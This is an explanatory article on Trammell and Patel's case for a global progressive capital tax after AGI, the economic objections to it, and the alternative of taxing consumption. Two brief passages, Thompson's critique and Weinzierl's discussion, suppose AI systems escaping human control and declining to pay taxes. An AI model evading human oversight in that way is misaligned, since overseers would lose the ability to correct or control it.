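# Philip Trammell's proposals for taxing capital after AGI

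## How Trammell gets from Piketty to taxing capital

Philip Trammell is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence could change economic growth and the distribution of income. He took his doctorate at Oxford, worked as a postdoc at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and by June 2026 was Head of Economics at Epoch AI, which researches the course of AI development. His case for taxing capital comes mainly from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and published on 29 December 2025. Trammell and Patel (2025) ask what happens to inequality after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do essentially all the work people now do. They conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. They see a global and highly progressive tax on capital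 as "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from growing extreme, unless the rich become unusually philanthropic.

The title plays on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Both judgments depend on how easily capital can replace labor.

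### Complements, substitutes and the capital share

In this debate, capital means everything productive other than human labor, including machines, buildings, software, AI systems and robots. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to capital's owners, and the labor share is the rest, which people earn by working. In rich countries the capital share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

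As the stock of capital grows, each unit of it tends to earn less, because a worker who has two hammers gains little from a third. Whether capital's share of total income rises or falls depends on how fast the return falls. Capital and labor are called gross substitutes if accumulation raises the capital share and gross complements if it lowers it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by one percent relative to the cost of capital. An elasticity above one means that capital and labor are gross substitutes, and an elasticity below one means that they are gross complements.

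Take an economy with capital worth 300 and yearly output of 100, where capital earns 10 percent. Now double the capital and keep the number of workers fixed. The standard constant-elasticity formula gives these results for a low and a high elasticity:

| | Before | After doubling, elasticity 0.56 | After doubling, elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capital | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| Income of capital owners | 30 | 24 | 54 |
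| Wages | 70 | 95 | 74 |
| Capital share | 30% | 20% | 42% |

With the low elasticity, owners double their capital but end up with less income than before, while workers gain. With the high one, owners' income grows faster than workers'. Wages rise in both cases, so the labor share can fall without pay falling. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI in an ageing economy, has the same threshold. More AI capital lowers the labor share only if AI and labor are gross substitutes, and wages can rise at the same time.

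The extreme case is what economists call an AK economy, in which output Y equals capital K times a constant A. One example is robots that build robots without human help, where the return on an additional robot is the same however many already exist. If each robot builds 0.4 of a new one per year and a tenth of the stock wears out, a thousand robots can become 1,300 in a year, and a billion can become 1.3 billion.

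### Piketty on the past

Piketty observed that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. For example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel accept this but disagree with him about how it affects income. They point out that two firms grow most of America's carrots without causing concern, because concentrated ownership of something matters little for income inequality if that thing earns a small part of total income. So a growing concentration of capital would reinforce itself only if accumulation also raised capital's share of income, or at least did not lower it. In their reading of history, accumulation lowered returns and raised wages, so the process corrected itself.

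The most direct evidence comes from two reviews of statistical estimates, both of which put the average elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They found a long-run elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy, and reported that researchers disagree on the exact value. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two choices of method.

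Trammell and Patel add some indirect evidence. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor is the bottleneck. If it were not, they would do better to save capital. With a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, for example, making the robots one percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. And if capital could already replace labor easily, growth should have kept accelerating as technology improved, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. As they present it, Piketty's opposing evidence is that the capital share dipped in mid-20th-century Britain and France even though capital was scarce relative to output. They suggest possible causes such as heavy regulation of capital in those years, and cite work by the economist Matthew Rognlie in which the anomaly disappears after corrections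 for housing, depreciation and prices. They also note that the capital share in the US nonfarm business sector has lately risen to as much as 44 percent, which fits their view less well.

The economist Morten Støstad objected that Piketty never claimed wealth concentration must rise forever. Piketty (2015), in *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics*, likewise called the idea that inequality is bound to increase indefinitely "a common simplification" of his book. Piketty (2016), in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, explained that families continually suffer shocks such as bad investments, many heirs, or a spendthrift generation. These shocks keep some fortunes falling while others rise, so wealth inequality settles at a finite level. That level rises steeply with the gap between the return on capital (r) and the growth rate of the economy (g). In his simulations,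 widening the gap from two to three percentage points raises the top one percent's share of wealth from 20–30 percent to 50–60 percent.

Piketty also wrote that easy substitution of capital for labor was "not my favored interpretation" of the historical data. He preferred an explanation based on real estate prices and bargaining power, though he accepted that robots might matter later. Trammell and Patel therefore refute a somewhat more rigid position than the one Piketty took in those essays. This only slightly weakens their argument about the future, which depends on the claim that the shocks themselves may fade.

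### What full automation changes

Capital accumulation used to limit inequality by lowering returns for owners and benefiting workers, because new capital needed people to run it. Once robots can do that work, each additional machine earns about as much as the last, so faster saving by one owner no longer lowers other owners' returns or benefits workers. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100%. Poor countries would lose out as well, because they have grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment that makes underused labor productive. Without that source of growth, income per person would roughly track the capital each country started with.

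Initial inequality depends on who owns what when the shift comes. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first cited 0.83 for wealth but replaced it in January 2026 because they suspected an error in the source.) If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all capital, income inequality would rise to about 0.75, the same as wealth inequality.

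About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly ordinary homes, which contribute nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares should do much better, but they are concentrated in few hands. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for public stock ownership is well over 0.9. They infer this from the holdings of broad groups, since no direct estimate seems to exist. The wealthiest one percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the bottom half own one percent. They suggest that after full automation the income Gini might settle around 0.95, even if everyone from then on saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014.

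Any lasting difference in saving or returns would then widen the gap further. Suppose two fortunes start equal and, after their owners' spending, one grows at 12 percent a year and the other at 10. The faster-growing fortune is about 2.5 times as large as the other after 50 years and about 37 times as large after 200. Most of the divergence comes late, so it depends heavily on whether heirs split or squander the money before then. Trammell and Patel think heirs may do less of either than in the past, because people can tie up fortunes in trusts and may come to live much longer. New entrepreneurs, who now join the ranks of the rich, would also disappear once AI systems start the companies instead.

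Trammell and Patel expect unequal returns partly because small investors mostly cannot buy shares in private companies. These companies held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value. This is one of the weaker parts of the argument. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell guessed that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to own a share of the whole market, despite the recent trend in the other direction. But even if returns were equal, persistent differences in saving would produce the same divergence more slowly.

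### Whether the labor share goes to zero

All of this assumes that capital ends up with nearly all income, which several readers of the essay doubted. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rising capital share is plausible, but that a share near 100 percent requires narrow conditions. He argued that either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must accumulate without limit while labor keeps some value. Unlimited accumulation requires the return on the next machine to stay above depreciation plus impatience, the extra return savers want for putting off consumption. Albrecht put depreciation for cutting-edge AI hardware at perhaps 30 percent a year and impatience at 3 percent, so the return would have to stay above 33 percent indefinitely, however much capital had accumulated.

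Much of that 30 percent is obsolescence. A chip loses value because next year's chip is better, so the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also raises the return that investors need. In the robot example, a machine that builds 0.4 of a robot a year meets Albrecht's required return. If it builds only 0.3, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not carry the capital share to 100 percent, and a footnote in the original essay grants something close to his condition: net returns hold up only if capital by itself can grow exponentially. Trammell and Patel expect it to, and write of interest rates many times higher than 5 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of how productive self-building machinery would be, so the hurdle could turn out to be trivial or decisive. Two details of Albrecht's case are weaker.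 Under perfect substitution, labor's share vanishes only if machines vastly outnumber workers, so that route needs accumulation too. And a shortage of land could halt the growth of machines without rescuing wages, because the income might go to landowners. If he is right about the stopping point, people without capital would still earn a fifth or more of total income between them, which puts a ceiling on the spiral but leaves a far more unequal society than today's. (He also argues that capital taxes lower wages, which is a separate dispute.)

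Another critic, the technology and business writer Ben Thompson, argued in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that "humans want humans" in art, conversation and courtship, and will pay for them. He noted that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about one percent now, and that the rest found work nobody had imagined. He also asked why people should care who owns the robots if the robots meet all their material needs, and doubted that AI that capable would remain under human control and subject to today's property law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* lists similar unstated premises, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that property claims hold indefinitely, at any scale.

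Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind and teaches at the University of Chicago, has worked out the demand side more fully. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, and expects workers to move into it as they once moved off farms. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a single art print by a human than for one by an AI. When they learned that 500 copies existed, the price of the human print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print did not change. He reads this as a sign that buyers had been paying for a connection with the artist. On Patel's podcast, he declined to forecast how large the sector will become because he lacks the data. He did say that it would include a doctor whose every task is automated except giving the diagnosis in person, and that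 concert performers are the wrong comparison.

Trammell first answered by defining "full automation" in a note added to the essay on 9 January 2026. He uses the term to mean that machines can make every good, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. By this definition, people may still work, and their wages may be very high. A preference for human baristas does not refute this unless customers keep shifting their spending towards human-made coffee as machine-made coffee gets cheaper.

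He then took up that possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published in March, and began by making the critics' case for them. Suppose a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Labor's share of spending can rise as machines become abundant, even when the consumer has no strong preference for human work. In this example, machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most one. But prices depend on the value of the last unit, and for machine goods that value falls sharply as they become more plentiful. With L fixed at 1, labor gets about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

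Trammell nonetheless concluded that a taste for human-made goods will probably slow the fall in the labor share without reversing it. Other things, such as beaches and historical artifacts, will also stay scarce, and buyers may never get enough of some uses of capital, such as military competition. Human services also take time to consume, so even a free live performance loses its appeal if something far better is on that evening. He puts most weight on new products, which give people other things to spend on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of more horses, cheese and yurts and end up spending everything on singers, without foreseeing cars and telephones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth now because rivals kept inventing other sodas.

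The history is suggestive, but products sold as human-made have not yet had to compete with machines that can do everything else. Trammell concedes this. When Patel asked him about it in June 2026, he said his central prediction was that new varieties of machine-made goods will keep the human share small, "though it could go either way". He said that nothing has yet been automated along its entire supply chain, and that even in computers and electronics about half the value still goes to labor at some stage of the chain. He added that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most, so their tastes may come to determine most spending. Imas countered that if returns fall, the rich will have less reason to invest and will consume more.

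Trammell has since relied less on the limit in arguing for redistribution. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho 2026), which he wrote with his Epoch AI colleague Anson Ho, starts from the possibility that the capital share rises greatly even though many well-paid jobs remain. This would still tend to make incomes much more unequal.

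## A progressive tax on capital, and the case for taxing consumption instead

When nearly all income comes from capital, a government that wants to limit inequality has little else to tax. Trammell and Patel therefore take up Piketty's best-known recommendation, a heavy tax on capital at rates that rise with the owner's wealth. They mean a tax on wealth itself or, failing that, on the income it earns. They give no rates or thresholds and do not estimate the revenue.

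Piketty's 2013 book set out a more specific plan, which OR Books summarizes as a yearly tax on people's net wealth (their assets minus their debts). The first €1 million would be exempt, the next €4 million would be taxed at 1 percent, and anything above €5 million at 2 percent. Piketty (2014), in *El capital en el siglo XXI*, the book's Spanish edition, estimated that the tax would raise about €300 billion a year, or 2 percent of Europe's GDP. Roughly the richest 2.5 percent of people, who owned about 40 percent of all wealth, would pay it.

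Piketty wanted to tax wealth because the very rich declare little income relative to their wealth. His example, which Progress in Political Economy retells, was the L'Oréal heiress Liliane Bettencourt, who declared about €5 million a year on a fortune of more than €30 billion. A 100 percent income tax would have collected only €5 million a year from her, while a 2 percent wealth tax would have collected about €600 million. He has since proposed far steeper rates. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, calculated that they would take 5 percent a year of a fortune of €2.5 million and more than 60 percent a year of one above $1 billion.

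The 2013 rates would take a much smaller share of returns in the economy that Trammell and Patel expect. A 2 percent wealth tax takes a third of a 6 percent return, but only a fifteenth of a 30 percent return. To stop fortunes from diverging, though, the tax only has to offset the difference between their growth rates. For the two fortunes described earlier, growing at 12 and 10 percent a year, an extra tax of about two percentage points on the faster-growing one would be enough. Piketty's original schedule could not stop divergence among the very rich, because it would tax fortunes of €1 billion and €100 billion alike at almost exactly 2 percent.

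Trammell and Patel also want to spread "real power", meaning enough leverage to demand a say in how laws are written and resources allocated. A government that taxed the spending of the rich could keep everyone comfortable while a few families still owned the factories and robots. They say wide ownership is presumably the main reason to keep private property at all once machines do the work. They expect redistribution to be politically easier than it is today, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

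### What the tax would cost

Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would be inefficient, much more so than taxing capital is now. Any tax on the return to saving makes future consumption more expensive relative to present consumption, so people save less. This lowers the level of output in an ordinary economy, but it lowers the growth rate in an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital.

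To illustrate the ordinary case, suppose that capital earns a third of all income, machines never wear out, and savers insist on a fixed return after tax. A 50 percent tax on capital income then forces the pre-tax return to double. The return rises only when capital becomes scarcer, and in the standard (Cobb-Douglas) version of this model the capital stock must fall by about 65 percent. Output falls by about 29 percent, but afterwards the economy grows as fast as before, because its long-run growth rate depends on how fast technology improves.

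In the AK case, suppose capital always earns 30 percent and people discount the future at 4 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the economy grows at the after-tax return minus the discount rate. Without a tax, growth is 30 − 4 = 26 percent. A 50 percent tax on capital income cuts growth to 15 − 4 = 11 percent. After 20 years, with continuous compounding, the untaxed economy is about 20 times as large as the taxed one.

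People in the taxed economy do consume more at first. Without the tax, households spend only 4 percent of the capital stock each year, about an eighth of output, and reinvest the rest. If the government taxes capital income and hands out the proceeds in equal payments, total spending starts at 19 percent of the capital stock. Spending in the untaxed economy takes about ten years to overtake spending in the taxed one. So the 50 percent tax transfers consumption from later years to earlier ones as well as from rich to poor, and how bad it looks depends on how much weight one gives to people living decades after the transition.

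Trammell and Patel mention two things that could offset some of the damage a capital tax would do to growth, though they do not expect either to cancel it. First, a capital tax today encourages people to invest too much in education instead, and this distortion would disappear once human skills lost their value. Second, governments could subsidize saving by the poor to replace some of the saving lost by the rich.

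### The case for taxing consumption

The economist Tom Holden drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. If capital taxes now affect only the level of output but would affect its growth rate in a capital-driven economy, then they become less attractive as the labor share falls. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Holden in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* and suggested higher taxes on things the wealthy buy disproportionately, such as paintings and yachts. He also proposed taxing good homes in good locations, and health care, on which he expects people to spend much more as they live longer. The economist Basil Halperin pointed out that consumption and fixed factors such as land could still be taxed, so a capital tax is not the only option.

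A flat consumption tax does not penalize saving. If the tax takes half of everything a person spends, a dollar spent today buys 50 cents' worth of goods. The same dollar invested for a year at a 30 percent return and then spent buys 65 cents' worth. Waiting still yields 30 percent more, as it would without the tax. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that gain to 15 percent.

Trammell accepted this in an addition to the essay dated 3 January 2026. He wrote that in an AK economy, a flat tax on consumption with equal payments to everyone creates no inefficiency. In a footnote crediting Holden, he also granted that taxing consumption could equalize after-tax income. But he maintained that it could not keep wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal. A flat consumption tax takes the same share of every fortune in present value, because an owner who reinvests today pays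 more tax later. If large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones, the tax slows their rise, but in the limit a few owners still end up with all the capital. To prevent that, a person's future tax bill has to rise faster than wealth, so that someone a hundred times richer eventually pays more than a hundred times as much.

A progressive consumption tax would meet this condition, but unlike a flat one, it would discourage saving, as a capital tax does. Savers whose spending grows over time would face a higher rate later than they do now. Trammell and Patel therefore regard progressive taxes on consumption and on capital income as roughly equivalent. Governments could reduce the disincentive to save by raising the tax brackets in line with average spending, so that only people whose spending grew faster than average would move into higher ones. But those people are the persistent savers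 whose fortunes pull away from everyone else's, and a tax that stops this divergence has to discourage their saving.

Trammell and Patel also see a risk that, under consumption taxes, the rich may delay spending until a government lowers the rate. If the tax falls from half of spending to a quarter, each dollar buys 50 percent more, and the money has been earning a return in the meantime. People who live on monthly payments cannot delay their spending this way. The efficiency of the flat tax depends on people believing that the rate will never change, which no democracy can promise. Capital taxes change with governments too, but a yearly wealth tax at least raises some revenue while the owner waits.

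Taxing luxuries such as Cowen's yachts has a related problem, since many of the largest fortunes go mostly unspent. On his podcast, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg holds most of his wealth as Meta stock and prefers to let it compound. A luxury tax would raise little revenue from such people and would not reduce their control of companies.

Trammell has since become more open to consumption taxes as a source of revenue. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he separated the question of what to tax from what to hand out. He suggested that a government could raise money from a broad tax, for example on consumption, then buy shares in AI companies and distribute them to everyone. He thought this would probably be better than expropriating one company that everybody has heard of, and not very different in effect from redistributing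 shares directly. It also answers part of his own objection, because it spreads ownership without taxing wealth. But the recipients would have to hold on to their shares, and the government would have to keep buying more as long as large fortunes grew faster than small ones.

### Who pays while people still work

Albrecht objects in Economic Forces that, in the decades before labor loses its value, the people who hand over a capital tax may not be the ones who bear its cost. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they respond to the tax by investing less until the pre-tax return has risen enough to restore it. With fewer machines, workers produce and earn less, so in the long run they bear the tax instead of the owners.

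Albrecht adds that a worldwide agreement would not help. It could stop owners from moving capital to a country with lower taxes, but not from spending their money instead of investing it. He also thinks AI makes the problem worse, because the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more sharply firms cut back on capital when it becomes more expensive.

The table below works this out for a 20 percent tax on capital income. It is again an illustration, with no depreciation and a fixed after-tax return. The first column is the ordinary economy described above, with an elasticity of substitution of one. The other columns change one feature at a time. The last row assumes that workers own no capital and receive all the revenue from the tax.

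| Long-run change | Capital share one third, elasticity 1 | Capital share one third, elasticity 4 | Capital share two thirds, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | −28% | −69% | −49% |
| Wages | −11% | −7% | −36% |
| Wages plus all tax revenue | −1.6% | −3.2% | −10% |

Albrecht is right that workers lose from the tax even when they receive all the revenue, and that they lose more when capital can easily replace labor. But the extra loss comes from having less capital left to tax, since wages fall less than in the ordinary economy. A high capital share does much more harm than easy substitution. If AI raises the capital share to two thirds while workers still depend on machines to be productive, the same 20 percent tax eventually lowers wages by more than a third.

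In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel uses Albrecht's argument against taxes on computing power and adds that taxing the ordinary return on invested wages is unfair because it taxes those wages a second time. This objection is reasonable today, but it is weaker after full automation, when the big fortunes consist mostly of returns on older fortunes.

Albrecht's mechanism also stops working in a pure AK economy, because the pre-tax return cannot rise however scarce capital becomes. In the AK example above, it stays at 30 percent, so a 50 percent tax leaves owners with 15 percent, and they cannot pass the loss on to workers because there are no wages. Owners still save less, as Albrecht says, but the result is slower growth. People who own no capital benefit from the payments at first but lose later, when a smaller tax on a faster-growing economy could have paid them more.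 Capital keeps accumulating as long as the after-tax return exceeds the discount rate of 4 percent, which in this example means any tax below about 87 percent.

So the case against a capital tax is strongest during the transition, when workers still need machines, and weakens as wages stop mattering. A government that waits until labor has lost its value would have to start taxing the richest people when they are already much richer, but one that starts early may lower the wages it wants to protect.

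The long-run comparison leaves out the years before the capital stock has shrunk, and including them can change the conclusion. Economists long relied on a result from the 1980s by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd that the best tax on capital eventually falls to zero, even for a government that cares mainly about workers. *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) showed that this does not follow from the models Chamley and Judd used. In Judd's model, workers spend everything they earn and capitalists do all the saving. If capitalists have logarithmic utility and the government cares only about workers, the best tax on wealth settles at one minus the discount factor. The discount factor is the value people place on consumption next year relative to this year. Straub and Werning set it at 0.95, which gives a tax of 5 percent of wealth a year, or about half of the net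 return.

Other assumptions about saving lead to very different optimal tax rates. If capitalists are reluctant to shift consumption between years, the news that taxes will rise makes them save more now, to make up for the income they will lose. The government can exploit this by raising the tax over time, and in one of Straub and Werning's examples it ends up at about 85 percent of wealth, including that year's return. If capitalists shift their consumption more readily, the optimal tax falls to zero, but this can take centuries. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, likewise traces Judd's finding of a zero tax to an implicit assumption about how saving responds to taxes.

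Straub and Werning agree with Albrecht that a permanent capital tax eventually leaves the economy with less capital. But they undermine the inference that workers should therefore not want one, because workers also collect revenue while capital is still plentiful. Their work weakens Holden's argument less because, like Chamley and Judd, they assume the government cannot tax consumption. They therefore do not show that a capital tax is better than a consumption tax when a government can choose either.

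### Consumption first, AGI capital later

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who thank Trammell for comments, make the fullest attempt to work out the order in which to use the two taxes. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, people still do most of the consuming, but labor loses its importance, so taxes on wages stop raising much revenue. If working hours respond to pay by a typical amount (an elasticity of 0.5), their formula implies that the most a government can collect from wages is half of output when the capital share is one third, and less than a tenth when it is 90 percent.

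They recommend consumption taxes for this stage. In an AK economy, a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a one-time levy on existing wealth. A tax that doubles all prices, for example, halves what every fortune can buy. It does not discourage saving, because the wealth already exists and new saving still earns its full return. In their model, a government could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked by setting the rate high enough and distributing the revenue equally. They would add a tax on capital income only if evasion, administrative costs or untaxed home production limited how high the consumption tax could go. Some capital taxation is always worthwhile in that case, because a small tax redistributes a good deal while distorting saving very little.

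This result seems to favor Holden, but much of it follows from how Korinek and Lockwood set up their model. Their households start with different amounts of wealth but are all equally patient, whereas Trammell's worry starts with people who persistently save more than others or earn higher returns on their savings. Korinek and Lockwood also judge the outcome by what people consume, so they would count a society as a complete success if everyone consumed the same amount, even if one family controlled the robots.

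In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems absorb most of what they produce, and little of it becomes human consumption that a government could tax. They model this as a single AI entity that owns all the capital and reinvests most of the output. The government must decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. With logarithmic utility, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent, however productive the AI is. Straub and Werning found the same formula for capitalists with logarithmic utility.

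Although Korinek and Lockwood call this a tax on capital income, they apply it to the remaining capital as well as to new output, so it works like a wealth tax. If capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, a 4 percent rate takes about a quarter of the growth. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the rate rises to about 11 percent and the tax takes nearly two thirds of the growth.

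Korinek and Lockwood say that the second stage could arise even without AI systems that have goals of their own, if a small number of human owners consume all they want and reinvest the rest. This is close to what Trammell and Patel predict. The dispute over consumption taxes therefore depends heavily on what the richest people do with their money. A flat tax on consumption will reach it without slowing growth if they or their heirs eventually spend it, but only a tax on capital will reach money that is never spent.

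Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish the ordinary return on capital, which investors need before they will invest, from rents, the extra profits that come from a monopoly or control of a scarce resource. A government that can identify rents can tax them heavily at either stage without discouraging investment. Michel, who opposes new AI taxes, agrees that governments should tax rents but thinks existing taxes already do. If a few AI companies come to earn large monopoly profits, both sides could support taxing those profits even if they still disagree about taxing ordinary returns.

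The economist Matthew Weinzierl, in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), doubts that capital taxes would be as radical as optimal tax theory makes them sound, since most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits. He thinks they do so partly because it makes the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard models leave out and that would grow as AI made its owners richer. He also expects slower investment to matter less in a world of abundance. But he sees little point in designing taxes for a world in which AI systems have escaped human control, since it is unclear why those systems would agree to pay.

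## Capital flight, tax competition and a global agreement

The calculations so far assume that a government can reach the capital it wants to tax. If only one country imposes the tax, owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect this to make a capital tax hard to enforce even if democracy survives. People care much more about where they live than about where their investments are, so a tax on capital located in a country drives out investment far faster than a tax on wages drives out workers. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital at lower rates than income from work.

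Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing the wealth AI creates, gives rough figures for the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on corporate profits in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes and social contributions average 34.9 percent of the cost of employing someone. The average corporate tax rate is 20.2 percent. This comparison overstates the gap because shareholders also pay tax on dividends and capital gains, though they can often postpone those taxes for years.

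Multinationals also shift profits to low-tax countries without moving any machines. The OECD estimates that this costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. Trammell and Patel set profit shifting aside because they do not know whether automation will make it easier. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital*, an Oxford working paper, describes a popular argument that high tax rates no longer drive factories away once companies can shift their profits instead. If the argument is right, the revenue that governments now lose to tax havens shows little about how readily companies would move their machines.

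### How automation speeds up relocation

Companies usually move capital abroad by directing new investment to another country rather than by shipping existing factories, so the speed of relocation depends on how fast old equipment wears out and how fast the total stock of capital grows. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. After one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other.

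Suppose the investor starts with 100 in each country, earns 5 percent a year and reinvests everything in the low-tax country. If nothing wears out, the capital in the high-tax country stays at 100, and the capital in the low-tax country reaches 200 after about eight years. If 30 percent of the machines wear out each year and 5 percent is the return after replacing them, the high-tax country has 70 left after one year and the low-tax country has 140. The table adds two more cases, and its figures leave out the tax payments.

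| Return after depreciation | Depreciation | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much | Capital left in the high-tax country by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8 years | 100% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 3 years | 78% |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year | 70% |
| 100% | None | 7 months | 100% |

Trammell and Patel discuss only the first and last cases, for which they give rounder figures of a decade and a year. Fast depreciation does more damage than high returns to the country that raises its tax. With a 100 percent return and no depreciation, the country misses out on the boom but keeps its factories and the revenue from them. With 30 percent depreciation, it has only 17 percent of its original capital left after five years. Depreciation this fast does not require AGI, since the rate for AI chips is about 30 percent a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for equipment. Trammell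 and Patel expect depreciation to keep rising, partly because equipment is becoming more complex.

They also expect automation to remove the main thing that ties capital to a place, its need for workers. Those workers often have scarce skills, and most would not follow a factory to an empty desert. A factory run by robots could go almost anywhere until natural resources become a serious constraint. New technology might even let large amounts of capital operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

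The need for workers also limits how much capital a tax can drive out. As investment leaves a country, each remaining machine has more workers and earns more, until after-tax returns match those elsewhere. In the ordinary economy of the earlier table, a country that imposes a 20 percent tax on capital income alone loses about 28 percent of its capital before the outflow stops. In an AK economy where machines are equally productive everywhere, their return never rises to make up for the tax, so any lasting difference in tax rates would eventually draw all new investment to the country with the lower rate. Brian Albrecht's warning in Economic Forces that workers end up bearing a capital tax therefore applies most strongly to a country acting alone during the transition, when wages can still fall and investors can already leave.

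### Tax havens that outgrow their critics

Today's tax havens have small real economies, so other governments can pressure them. In 2010, the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which threatened a 30 percent tax on US payments to any foreign bank that failed to report its American customers. Trammell and Patel credit the law with ending Switzerland's banking secrecy. Switzerland had much more to lose from such a penalty than the United States did.

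A tax haven full of self-multiplying machines might not stay small. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's capital, nothing wears out, and investors everywhere put all their new investment there. At a 5 percent return, it would have more than half of the world's capital after 14 years. At 100 percent, it would take one year. These are upper limits on the haven's growth, since some investors would keep their money at home. But Trammell and Patel argue that such a country could soon pose an economic or military threat to anyone who tried to sanction it.

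They cite Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which the researcher Tom Davidson sets stricter conditions. Davidson argues that growth after AGI may accelerate as an economy gets larger, so an early lead keeps widening. But countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output and then stop its technology from spreading, which he thinks would take a large and coordinated effort. His candidates are the United States, China and their allies. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and he estimates its share would reach about 70 percent if it gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution.

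A small haven meets neither condition. It would have to grow on other countries' capital, and Davidson points out that no country can make advanced chips by itself. Other governments could cut the haven off until it had built an entire supply chain of its own. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it was months or years ahead in AI, unless it faced a military attack or a very strong trade embargo. Governments that wanted to enforce a tax agreement would have good reason to impose such an embargo early.

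Investors would also have to trust the haven. A government strong enough to ignore foreign sanctions could seize foreign-owned factories, and nobody could make it return them. So the haven most likely to defeat a global capital tax is a great power that already protects its own investors and is hard for other countries to sanction.

Such a country could gain on its rivals without attracting any of their capital. In the AK example from the previous section, a 50 percent tax on capital income lowers growth from 26 to 11 percent. If two countries start at the same size and only one imposes the tax, the other is about 4.5 times as large after ten years of continuous compounding. An autocracy may find it easier to choose faster growth because it can ignore citizens who want to consume more now. In a March 2026 interview on Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast, Trammell discussed whether autocracies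 could outgrow democracies. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill had discussed on the same podcast in January why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in a rapid industrial expansion. A democracy could respond by taxing consumption, but that would leave ownership concentrated.

Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help countries cooperate. AI systems might detect cheating sooner, so that punishment follows faster. They might also let governments commit to imposing sanctions that hurt both sides, a threat that a tax haven might otherwise dismiss as a bluff. This second idea is less reassuring, because a haven could use the same technology to commit itself never to give in.

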